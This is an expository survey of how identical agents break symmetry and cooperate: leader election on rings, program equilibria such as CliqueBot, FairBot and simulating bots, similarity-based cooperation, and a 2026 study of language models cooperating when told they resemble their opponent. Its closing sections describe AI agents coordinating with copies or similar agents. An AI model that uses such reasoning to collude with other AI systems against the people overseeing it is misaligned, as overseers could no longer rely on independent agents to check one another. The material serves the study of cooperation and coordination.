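Copies that can try again will eventually succeed. Two copies need two attempts on average, and three copies need 4.5 if all of them choose again after every failure. *Spatial dispersion* studies problems of this kind, in which players try to reach distinct locations and see one another's choices after each round. The paper contrasts this with the more familiar problem of getting everyone to the same place.

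Copies that can see earlier choices can use a faster method. Any copy that is alone on its option stays there, and the others choose again among the remaining options. After the first attempt by three copies, there is a 2/3 chance that exactly one copy is alone. The other two then need two more attempts on average. If all three chose the same option, they start again. The average number of attempts, E, satisfies E = 1 + E/9 + (2/3) × 2, so E is about 2.6. Once the copies have all chosen different options, they need no more random numbers for as long as they remember their choices.

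### Copies that do not know which one they are

Finney was responding to a thought experiment that Dai (2002) had posed two days earlier in *SSA and game theory*. Two copies of a person, A and B, each choose option 1 or 2 without knowing which copy they are. Their choices determine what the person wins. The numbers in the table are illustrative and fit Dai's description, in which the person prefers a TV and a stereo to two TVs.

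| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | Good TV and stereo: 10 | Two good TVs: 8 |
| A chooses 2 | Worse TV and stereo: 5 | Worse TV and good TV: 7 |

Dai analysed this as a game. A copy that expects the other to choose 1 gets 10 by doing the same. If it chooses 2, it gets 5 or 8 with equal probability, an average of 6.5, so it has no reason to deviate. With these values, it also has no reason to deviate if it expects the other to choose 2, since matching gives 7 and deviating gives 6.5 on average. The copies would therefore have to settle on option 1 in advance.

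Finney objected that two copies running the same deterministic program can never reach the outcomes worth 5 and 8, so they should pick the better of the two outcomes that remain. Finney applied the same reasoning to a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which neither copy knows which prisoner it is, and recommended cooperating. Dai's analysis had rejected cooperation because a copy that expects the other to cooperate does better by defecting.

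Finney's point is correct for deterministic copies with the same input, but it also implies that such copies cannot achieve some outcomes. Suppose the person wanted two good TVs most of all. A would have to choose 1 and B would have to choose 2, which the copies could never do without randomness. If each copy flipped a private fair coin, they would succeed a quarter of the time, and no biased coin would do better. Their choices would differ half the time, but in half of those cases the wrong copy would choose 1. Private noise can make copies differ but cannot control which copy does what, whereas labels can do both.

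### Choosing one output or a whole map

Labels are not enough if the copies reason about them in the wrong way. Dai proposed updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory, and later found this problem in its first version. According to the reference page *updateless decision theory*, an agent following the theory tries to make the decision it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. It evaluates an act without first using its observations to narrow down which situation it is in.

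In Dai's example, two copies receive the numbers 1 and 2 and earn $10 each if they choose different options. To evaluate option A, the copy that sees 1 needs to know what its function would return for the input 2 if the function returned A for the input 1.

Suppose the agent concludes that if it chooses A, the other copy will too. By symmetry, if it chooses B, the other copy will choose B, so both options look worthless. If it instead concludes that the other copy would do the opposite, both options look worth $10, so it breaks the tie, perhaps by taking the first option alphabetically. The other copy reasons the same way and also takes A, so both get nothing.

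Dai's fix was to have each copy set its number aside and choose a whole input-output map. There are four:

| Choice for input 1 | Choice for input 2 | Payoff for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps tie for best. Both copies break the tie with the same rule, so they select the same map, say the one in the second row. Each copy then looks up its own number in that map, so copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B. The tie is now harmless because the copies are choosing between plans that both work, instead of between single acts that work only in the right combination.

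A commenter disputed that the first version had failed. An agent of that kind also needs beliefs about what each output implies, and some beliefs lead to success. If copy 1 believes that copy 2 will take B, and copy 2 believes that copy 1 will take A, they choose differently. Another commenter called this cheating, because a designer could make an agent do anything by giving it suitable beliefs.

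The first commenter then proposed conditions that do not mention the right answer. The agent must be certain what each output would lead to. Its prediction for the output it chooses must come true, and its prediction for the other output must match what would happen if someone changed only that output. Only two sets of beliefs meet these conditions, and the agent earns the full $10 with either.

This shows only that the first version can succeed. In one set of beliefs copy 1 takes A, and in the other copy 2 does. If each copy adopts the set in which it takes A, both take A and earn nothing. The critic also saw no basis for certainty, because nothing in the problem favours one set over the other. The designer still has to choose a set for both copies, which is the same as the choice between maps in Dai's fix.

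Difficulties can also arise without ties. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two copies which of two buttons to press, and may give them different instructions. They get $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing otherwise. An agent that relies on proofs and has been told to press button 1 looks for a proof of what it will earn if every copy with that instruction obeys, but it may not find one because its payoff also depends on a copy with a different instruction. An agent that compares whole maps can prove that "always obey" earns $500. An agent that uses probabilities might succeed without comparing whole maps, since obeying looks better unless it makes the other copy less likely to obey. So whether the first version fails depends partly on how the agent reasons about its other copies.

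### Electing a leader on a ring

Computer scientists had studied a similar problem decades earlier. In leader election, identical processors must choose exactly one of themselves by passing messages. Angluin introduced the problem for anonymous networks, in which processors have no identifying numbers. According to *Symmetry breaking in anonymous networks*, Angluin used coverings, an idea from topology, to identify networks where election is impossible.

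In a ring network, each processor is connected to two neighbours. In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh describe Angluin's argument for a ring of four. Opposite processors can always remain in the same state, so if one declares itself the leader, the other does too.

*Leader Election* gives a short proof for rings of any size in which all processors work in step:

1. All the processors start in the same state.
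2. In each round, they send the same messages, receive the same messages and do the same calculation.
3. They therefore end each round in the same state, and can never single out one of their number.

The shape of the network can allow identical processors to act differently. In a star, the processor at the centre has more neighbours than the others, so it can become the leader. Telling the processors how many of them there are does not help, because they all receive the same number.

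Itai and Rodeh gave each processor its own random number generator. Their simplest algorithm works on a ring of n processors that share a clock and know n. All the processors start as active, and the algorithm repeats the following phase:

1. If a processors are active, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/a.
2. Each candidate sends a signal around the ring. Every processor counts the signals that pass, so all of them learn the number of candidates.
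3. If there is one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next phase. If there are none, the same processors try again.

With three active processors, the chance of exactly one candidate is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/9. The chance of exactly two is 2/9, and those two then need two more phases on average. The overall average for three processors is about 2.17 phases. Itai and Rodeh proved that the average approaches 2.44 as the ring grows, so a ring of 1,000 processors needs only slightly more phases on average than a ring of three, although each phase takes longer.

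The processors can finish in fewer phases on average if they also record when each signal passes. Suppose two of four processors send signals. If the two are neighbours, each of the four records a different pattern over time, so a fixed rule can pick one of them. If the two are opposite each other, the ring is still symmetric and the processors must try again. The average falls to about 1.58 phases on large rings, but each processor needs more memory.

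No number of phases guarantees a leader, because the random numbers could keep matching. With two processors, the chance of having no leader after 20 phases is about one in a million. Once elected, the leader can send a counter around the ring that gives every processor a different number. Ten copies with a leader can therefore always choose ten different options.

### What the processors must know about the ring

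Even with private randomness, the processors need some information about the size of the ring. Otherwise a processor cannot determine whether it is the only leader.

*Dining Philosophers, Leader Election and Ring Size problems, in the quantum setting* (2017) outlines the reason. Suppose three processors in a ring elect a leader after drawing ten random bits each. In a ring of six, the second three have about a one in a billion chance of drawing the same bits as the first three. If they do, and those bits would have elected a leader in the smaller ring, each processor receives the same information as its counterpart there, so two processors declare themselves leader.

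The risk of such an error grows with the size of the ring. If a ring contains five billion separate stretches and each has a one in a billion chance of such an error, at least one error occurs with probability 99.3%. Itai and Rodeh used this kind of argument to prove that no algorithm can work out the size of every ring with any fixed chance of being right, if each processor must know when it has finished. *Time and Communication Complexity of Leader Election in Anonymous Networks* (2021) proves a similar result for electing a leader whom the processors cannot later replace. *Non-Uniform Content-Oblivious Leader Election on Oriented Asynchronous Rings* (2025) cites this limit as the reason its own algorithms, which have to stop, need information about n.

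The processors can do without the exact ring size n if they know a number N such that n is at least N and less than 2N. For example, a ring known to have between 5 and 9 members cannot be a doubled version of another ring in that range. An upper limit alone does not rule out every error, since a ring of 5 and its doubled version of 10 both fall under a limit of 100.

An upper limit on the ring's size can still be useful if rare errors are acceptable. Suppose up to 100 processors with a shared clock each draw a random number from one to a million, pass the numbers on for 100 steps, and make the holder of the largest number the leader. There are at most 4,950 pairs of processors, so the chance that any two numbers match is below 0.5%. Without a limit, Itai and Rodeh could find the ring's size with high probability, but only with an algorithm in which messages eventually stop and no processor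 can detect that they have stopped for good.

### Labels or noise

Labels work on the first attempt and let a designer decide which copy does what. But someone has to assign them, and they can get lost or corrupted. The agents also have to interpret them in the same way. Suppose two agents are labeled 9 and 10, and the agent whose label comes first should take A. If agent 9 sorts the labels as numbers, it puts 9 first and takes A. If agent 10 sorts them as text, it puts 10 first and also takes A. Exact copies would sort the labels the same way, but agents that have only behaved alike in the past might not.

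Noise can make identical copies act differently without anyone assigning them labels, but each copy needs a source of randomness that copying does not duplicate. A private random number is in effect a label that a copy draws for itself, and it does not distinguish two copies that draw the same number. If one draw is not reliable enough, the copies also need further attempts or a way to communicate.

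The choice is harder when one role is better than the other. Cigler and Faltings, in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, consider two agents competing for a resource that only one can use. It is efficient but unfair for one agent to always take the resource while the other always gives way. Both agents can instead choose at random, with probabilities that give neither a reason to change, but this fairer arrangement is inefficient.

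Suppose two copies earn $4 and $5 when they choose differently, and nothing when they match. A fixed rule that assigns a different choice to each label always gives one copy $4 and the other $5, while private fair coins give each an average of $2.25. If each copy wants the larger amount for itself, they can no longer agree on a rule just by looking for the best one, because the two best rules favour different copies. A shared coin can't make the copies choose differently on its own, but it could decide which label gets the $5, and each copy would then earn $4.50 on average.

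## Programs that read and simulate one another

Finney recommended that two copies cooperate because they run the same program. In a program game, players submit programs that can check this by reading each other's source code. Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns $3 if both programs cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, its player earns $4 and the other gets nothing. If the programs can't read each other's source code, defecting earns $1 more whatever the other program does. If they can, a program can cooperate with opponents that meet some condition and defect against the rest. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player could earn more by submitting a different one.

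A program can judge its opponent by comparing source code, searching for a proof of what the opponent will do, or running the opponent's program.

### Comparing source code

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who submit this program earn $3 each, and a player who switches to any other program earns at most $1, so this is a program equilibrium. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call the program CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Howard and McAfee each proposed it in the 1980s, but Howard wrote it in BASIC and McAfee as a mathematical formula, so their versions would defect against each other.

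Source comparison can separate programs over differences that don't affect how they act. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that changing a single comment makes two programs that compare source code defect. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gave the examples of an extra space and of a program written as "if different, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if equal, cooperate, else defect". A programmer would say that all these versions run the same algorithm, so the test is stricter than checking whether the opponent runs the same algorithm.

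Programmers have also tried looser checks, such as searching the opponent's code for particular words. Oesterheld recalled that the winner of one early tournament contained such words but defected anyway. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a built-in tool for simulating their opponents.

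Rice's theorem implies that no program can correctly determine, for every possible opponent, whether that opponent computes the same function as it does. The reason is that any program that gives answers can be modified so that it must first finish an extra calculation, whose result it ignores. The modified program computes the same function as the original if the calculation ends, and never answers if it doesn't. A test for "same function" would therefore determine whether any given calculation ends, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that. Rice's theorem extends the argument to every property that depends only on a program's function and that some programs have and others lack.

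A program in a prisoner's dilemma has an easier problem, because it only has to predict what the opponent will do against it. No procedure can do even this for every opponent, but a proof or a simulation often works.

### Searching for a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as FairBot can prove only true statements, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

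It is harder to see what two FairBots do against each other. Each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch put this question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one of them answered incorrectly at first. In fact, both programs cooperate, because of Löb's theorem. LaVictoire and colleagues give a short argument, which works even if different people wrote the two programs:

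1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. It can be split into a proof about each program, so each FairBot can find a proof that its opponent cooperates.
3. Both programs then cooperate.
4. A proof that both cooperate would therefore make it true that both cooperate, and the logic can prove this about itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, the logic can then prove that both cooperate. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

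The same theorem led the agent choosing between $5 and $10 to take the $5. In both cases the proof makes its own conclusion true, but here both players want the result.

The argument works for any act, not just cooperation. If two programs defect whenever they can prove that the opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate, they both defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved that when one of these programs meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs turns each into the other, and it turns every valid proof into a valid proof of the same length. One program must therefore cooperate while the other defects. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.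 Duclaux and colleagues checked this result by computer.

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and showed that two FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. If the limits are very small, neither program can complete any proof, so both defect. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the question of how large the limit must be as an open problem.

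Proof-based programs do not depend on spaces, comments or even the programming language, but they must be able to prove things about their opponent. This may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. The program then finds no proof and defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated.

### Simulating the opponent

A program that runs its opponent and copies the result could deal with a neural network. But if two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever acts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a little randomness:

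1. With a small probability e, cooperate without examining the opponent.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program, and do what it does.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation has probability e of ending the chain. The chain reaches at least n simulations with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, and adding these probabilities for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives an average length of (1 − e)/e. For e = 0.05, the average is 19 simulations, and fewer than 1 in 100 chains reach 100. The last simulated program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and the copying continues back to the start of the chain. Both programs therefore always cooperate, even though each acts partly at random.

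Against a program that always defects, the simulating program loses only with probability e. If e is 0.05, it earns $0.95 on average instead of $1. The defector earns 0.05 × $4 + 0.95 × $1 = $1.15, much less than the $3 it could have earned by cooperating. In general, a constant defector earns 1 + 3e dollars, so it gains nothing by defecting if e is at most 2/3. Reducing e to 0.01 cuts the simulating program's average loss to one cent but lengthens the average chain to 99 simulations.

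A program that simulates its opponents treats those that act alike the same way. If one opponent reaches its decision by computing x + x and another by computing 2x, the simulating program gets the same answer from both and responds in the same way. The random step is there to end the chain of simulations and gives no information about how the opponent works.

The table compares the three approaches, assuming that the proof-based program's limit is large enough.

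| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with one comment changed | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source comparison | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Proof-based | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Simulating | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability e |

Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that simulating and proof-based programs also cooperate with each other. The simulating program either copies FairBot's move or cooperates outright, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does. For FairBot, this is much like facing a copy of itself, so the argument from Löb's theorem still works. CliqueBot cooperates with neither program.

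Noise can make a more cautious opponent defect. Cooperating with a constant cooperator earns $3 when defecting would earn $4, so LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a constant defector. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent would defect with at least a certain probability. A simulating program with e = 0.05 defects against a constant defector 95% of the time. This version therefore cooperates with it if the required probability is 90%, but defects if it is 99%.

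A program may have reason not to exploit a constant cooperator. Oesterheld described a player who chooses at random from a series of programs. The simplest cooperates with everyone, the next cooperates only with opponents that would cooperate with the simplest, and each later program applies the same test using the one before it. An opponent that exploits the first program would then lose the cooperation of the second. But many tournament entrants submit naive programs, and Oesterheld thought that a player who wants to win should mostly try to exploit them.

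### Three players and runaway simulations

With three players, a program might try to simulate both opponents. Each simulation then starts two more with probability 1 − e, which gives an average of 2 − 2e new simulations. For e = 0.05 this average is 1.9, so the tenth level has about 613 simulations on average.

A run either stops at once, with probability e, or needs both of its simulations to finish, so the probability h that it ever finishes satisfies h = e + (1 − e)h². Cooper and colleagues show that, for e below 1/2, h is at most e/(1 − e), which is about 5% for e = 0.05. Raising e above 1/2 guarantees that the simulations end, but the program would then ignore its opponents more than half the time.

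Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough to make defecting unprofitable. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player either gives $1 to everyone, including itself, or keeps $2. If each program copies a randomly chosen opponent and e is 0.05, a player who switches to always defecting gains $1 but loses about $1.81, because each of the others then defects about 90% of the time.

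The method fails when the players need to know who defected first. In another game from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone $3 or defect by keeping $8. Player 1 can punish one of them by transferring $3 from it to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and finds that it defects, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3, so player 1 does not know which of them to punish.

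### Setting the simulated opponents' random numbers

Cooper and colleagues fixed the runaway simulations by having each program choose the random numbers that its simulated opponents receive. Their program works as follows:

1. Take a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and let T be how many come before the first number below e.
2. If T is 0, act at once.
3. Otherwise, simulate every player, including this one, with the first number removed from the list. Do the same with the first two removed, and so on until T numbers have been removed.
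4. Treat the results as the history of a repeated game and choose an act in response.

Suppose e is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. T is 2, so the program simulates all the players twice, once with the list starting at 0.31 and once with it starting at 0.02. Given the list starting at 0.02, the players act immediately, and their actions form the first round of the imagined game. Given the list starting at 0.31, they simulate that round and then respond to it, and their responses form the second round. The program then responds to both rounds. Every run ends because each simulation starts closer to the number that ends the process.

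A simulated program cannot detect that it is being simulated, because its shortened list looks like any other random list. Its situation is like that of a player in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability e. The player has a reason to cooperate because the current round may not be the last.

The programs repeat a lot of work unless they store their results. With three players and T = 10, a program that stores nothing would start 4¹⁰ − 1 simulations (about a million). Only 30 of these are distinct, one for each player in each of the ten rounds.

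### What shared randomness makes possible

If all the real programs receive the same list, they imagine the same history. Cooper and colleagues proved that, in this case, some set of these programs is an equilibrium for any average payoffs that the players could produce together, as long as each player gets more than its guaranteed minimum. This minimum is the most that a player can secure when the others try to keep its earnings as low as possible. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, it is $1.

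Tennenholtz had proved a similar result in 2004 for programs that compare source code. Both results also allow bad outcomes. For example, one player could always cooperate and earn $1.80 on average, while the other cooperates only 60% of the time and earns $3.40. The exploited player would accept this if the alternative were $1. Oesterheld said he had mixed feelings about results of this kind because so many of the equilibria they allow are unattractive.

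A game between three pirates shows why shared numbers matter. If all three cooperate, each gets 10 gold pieces. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, and the others get nothing. If any two hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does.

Suppose all three programs hire a lawyer in every round after a defection. A pirate who starts defecting in some round gets 14 if that round is the real one, which has probability e, and 9 otherwise. For e = 0.05, the expected payoff is 0.05 × 14 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.25, less than the 10 from cooperating.

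The players can generate the shared numbers themselves, without a trusted outsider. Each player puts a random string of bits in its program, and the programs combine the strings by writing 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If at least one player chooses a string at random and keeps it secret until everyone has submitted a program, the others cannot influence the result. The programs then use the combined string to generate their list. A string of fixed length can produce only a limited number of lists, so there is a largest possible T. A program that detected it had reached this limit could defect safely, because it could not be in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be very hard to exploit if the strings are long.

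The programs also have to use the same source of shared numbers. If their values of e differ slightly, they still halt, but they no longer play a simple repeated game.

### Why simulation falls short without shared randomness

If each program has only its own list, it can pass that list to the opponents it simulates. The simulations still end, but they produce a different history for each program. One program may simulate a defection and punish it while another simulates only cooperation. A punishment that needs two players to act together may then fail.

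In the pirate game, pirate 1 can exploit this by defecting with probability 3/4. It bases the decision on the number just after the first number below e. Removing numbers from the front of the list leaves this number in place, so within pirate 2's simulations, pirate 1 either defects every time or never does. Pirate 2 therefore detects the plan with probability at most 3/4, however many rounds it simulates. The same limit applies to pirate 3, whose list is independent.

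If pirates 2 and 3 hire a lawyer whenever they detect a defection, they do so together at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages at least 10.75 gold pieces. If they defect instead, pirate 1 averages at least 10.66. Both averages are more than 10, so cooperation by all three is not an equilibrium.

Cooper and colleagues proved that no program that relies only on simulation can solve this problem without shared randomness. When pirate 1's chain of simulations is long, pirate 2's chain must usually be even longer to deter pirate 1 from defecting. The same condition applies with the roles reversed, and the pirates cannot meet both conditions.

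Simulation still works in many games without shared numbers. In the game where player 1 can fine players 2 and 3, each player's act adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, so it does not matter whether two punishments coincide. A player that defects gains $5. The fine costs it $3, and it loses another $3 when the other player stops giving. The other players detect the defection with probability at least 1 − e, so the expected punishment is at least 6(1 − e) dollars, which exceeds $5 if e is below 1/6.

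Running more simulations can also help. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, player 2 does best by keeping everything a quarter of the time, for an average of $2.25. If player 1 runs two simulations with independent random numbers and requires both to return $4, player 2 does best by always returning $4, which earns it $2. Player 1 can repeat the test without starting an endless chain of simulations because player 2's program does not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can support without shared randomness.

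### Screening off private randomness

Programs that share a list of numbers may each have a private list as well. A program has no access to an opponent's private list, so it would have to simulate the opponent using its own. If it simulated several players this way, their actions might be correlated because they had all received the same numbers, although the real players' actions would not be.

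Cooper and colleagues avoid this by hiding any simulated act that might depend on private randomness. If a simulated program reads its private list of random numbers, the simulator records a special symbol instead of the act. The other programs can then punish a player for reading that list, just as they would punish a defection.

Ideally, the method would hide an act only if it depended on the private numbers. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for this, so the method checks whether the program reads the numbers at all. One program might read a private number, multiply it by zero, add the result to its calculation, and cooperate, while another might simply cooperate. They compute the same function, but only the first has its act hidden. The method therefore no longer treats all programs with the same behavior the same way.

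The rule is sensible if private randomness helps someone cheat. Oesterheld gave the example of a thief who chooses at random which of 20 resources to steal. If the others can guard only one resource, they have a 1 in 20 chance of stopping the thief, but they would always succeed if they could predict the choice. The rule is less appealing for someone choosing a password. Everyone would know a password drawn from shared numbers, so its owner would have to rely on the threat of punishment to stop others from using it.

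### Noise that others can read, predict or set

Private coins helped two copies choose different options because the coins were independent. A simulator that gives both simulated copies the same random numbers removes that independence, so it can't measure how often the real copies would differ. To do that, it would have to give them independent numbers.

A random number protects a player in matching pennies only if the opponent cannot work it out. If a program tosses a fair coin after the players have submitted their programs, an opponent can run it a thousand times and learn that it plays heads about half the time, but the opponent will still win only half the games. If the program instead calculates its "random" choice from a number in its source code, the opponent can repeat the calculation and win every time.

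The method of combining strings fails for a similar reason if one player sees the others' strings before choosing its own. That player can then choose the result. If the only other string is 1011, submitting 1011 makes the result 0000, and submitting 0100 makes it 1111. The player can also choose a result that looks random to everyone else.

Yet cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma becomes impossible if players can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent learns about it, and neither player randomises over programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibria then have the same outcomes as in the original game, so both players defect. For example, if an opponent only sees how a program behaves on a fixed set of test inputs, the program can cooperate on all of them and defect on the different input it gets in the real game.

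## Agents that are told how similar they are

CliqueBot and FairBot need the opponent's source code, which few real agents could get. Companies rarely publish their software, and a neural network can rarely take in another network as large as itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that each see only one number, which measures how different the two agents' policies are, with random noise added.

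### Cooperating below a threshold

Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the program game: $3 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $4 for a lone defector and nothing for the other player. Each player submits a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it sees is no higher than that threshold. The true difference is the gap between the two thresholds, and each agent sees this gap plus a private random number between 0 and 1.

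If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25. The first agent cooperates if its random number is at most 0.25, which happens 25% of the time, and the second cooperates 50% of the time. If both players submit 1, there is no gap and both agents always cooperate.

Neither player can then gain by changing their own threshold. A player who lowers it to 0.9 creates a gap of 0.1. That player's agent defects 20% of the time, which gains the player $0.20 on average, but the other agent defects 10% of the time, which costs the player $0.30. A player who raises the threshold also creates a gap and gains nothing from it. If mutual cooperation paid only $1.50 and a lone defector got $2.50, lowering the threshold would still gain $0.20 but would cost only $0.15, so cooperation would break down. With this kind of noise, mutual cooperation has to pay at least twice as much as mutual defection for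 cooperation to be stable.

The game has equilibria besides full cooperation. If both players submit 0.4, each cooperates 40% of the time, and neither gains by changing. Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium.

The amount of noise makes no difference by itself. If the random numbers run from 0 to 10 instead, the players can multiply their thresholds by 10 and get the same results. The shape of the noise matters more. A bell curve has no upper limit, so only an agent that cooperates with everyone would be certain to cooperate with its copy, and a defector could exploit that agent. If mutual cooperation pays $2 and a lone defector gets $3, the players' equilibrium thresholds are equal and no higher than the curve's peak. Each agent then cooperates at most half the time. Their noise is independent, so both cooperate in at most a quarter of games.

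Noise does more harm when a player can exploit it. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider players who try to fake the number so that the other agent sees no difference. Suppose the payoffs are again $3, $1, $4 and $0, and the trick works with probability s. Against an agent with a threshold of 1, a constant defector earns 1 + 3s dollars on average, which is more than $3 if s is above 2/3. The same limit of 2/3 applied to e in the simulating program.

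Telling agents a single number for how different they are can support as many equilibrium outcomes as giving them full access to each other's source code. Any outcome that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum is an equilibrium under some measure of difference, even if the measure can only be 0 or 1. But the proof uses a contrived measure, which is 0 for one chosen pair of policies and 1 for every other pair. More natural measures rule out the unequal bargains that access to source code allows. If each player's act adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, as it does here, then the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, provided that the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for copies, and lets a player choose any act while looking as different as possible.

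### Learning to respond to the number

Such an equilibrium is harder for agents to find by learning. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating meant reproducing a particular function with ten inputs and three outputs. The payoff was −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks took turns improving against each other. In all 26 runs they ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26.

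Cooperation is hard to start because an agent gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, and a network with random starting weights does not. The researchers therefore first trained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random networks. After this preparation, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 pairs was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

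The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparation but lost some of this cooperation when they trained against each other. A random network is a poor substitute for an opponent that has learned to exploit others, so the preparation may make agents too generous towards opponents that are only somewhat similar.

### Language models that receive a similarity score

Language models do not need this preparation, because they can reason about a score that a prompt describes in words. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on five games. Most of the tests used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The prompt gave a score from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10, for how similarly the two agents reason about a strategic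 problem. It also instructed the model to maximise its own points and stated that the other agent could see the score. Each model gave a probability for each act, and the researchers collected ten answers at every score.

In an earlier prompt, the researchers told the model only that it was a certain percentage similar to its opponent. Some models took this to mean a general resemblance, others a correlation between the two answers, and others a chance that both answers came from the same probability distribution. The researchers changed the wording because each reading could justify a different choice.

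| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches abruptly from never to always |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises from never to always over several scores |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both acts at every score and cooperates slightly more at high ones |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
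| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to 0% |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. A rate of 70% from ten answers has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the height of Claude Haiku's peak is uncertain, but the fall to 0% is far too large to be chance.

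The models seem to have cooperated out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasons each model wrote down before choosing. Maximising their own payoff was an important reason at every score, and the models rarely mentioned the players' total payoff. As the score rose, the models more often argued that both players would probably reach the same decision.

The wording of the score still mattered. When the prompt gave the score as a difference (for example, 30% different instead of 70% similar), Gemini behaved much as before and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

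To limit costs, the researchers chose fairly cheap models. They did not test the strongest models available by late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may respond differently. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory.

### The similarity equilibrium

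Many of the models reasoned that if they changed their choice, a similar partner might too. Kundu and colleagues model this with a similarity equilibrium. Suppose all the players follow the same strategy and one considers switching to another. Each of the others also switches with probability b, and otherwise keeps the original strategy. The players are in equilibrium if no switch would raise a player's expected payoff.

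If b is 0, nobody joins, and the result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If b is 1, everyone joins, so the players must all follow the strategy that gives the highest payoff when everyone follows it.

In the twin dilemma, b plays the same role as m, the probability that the two prisoners' reasoning really matches. A prisoner who switches to defecting gains $1,000 but loses $1,000,000 if the twin switches too, so mutual cooperation is stable if b is at least 0.001. Mutual defection is stable only if b is at most 0.001.

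An evidential prisoner who starts with even odds on the shared output cooperates if the probability q that the twin acts the same way is above 0.5005. Suppose that with probability b the twin does whatever the prisoner does, and otherwise it is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Then q = b + (1 − b)/2, so b = 2q − 1, and the condition is equivalent to b > 0.001. If each finished act flips with probability 0.1, q is 0.82 and b is 0.64.

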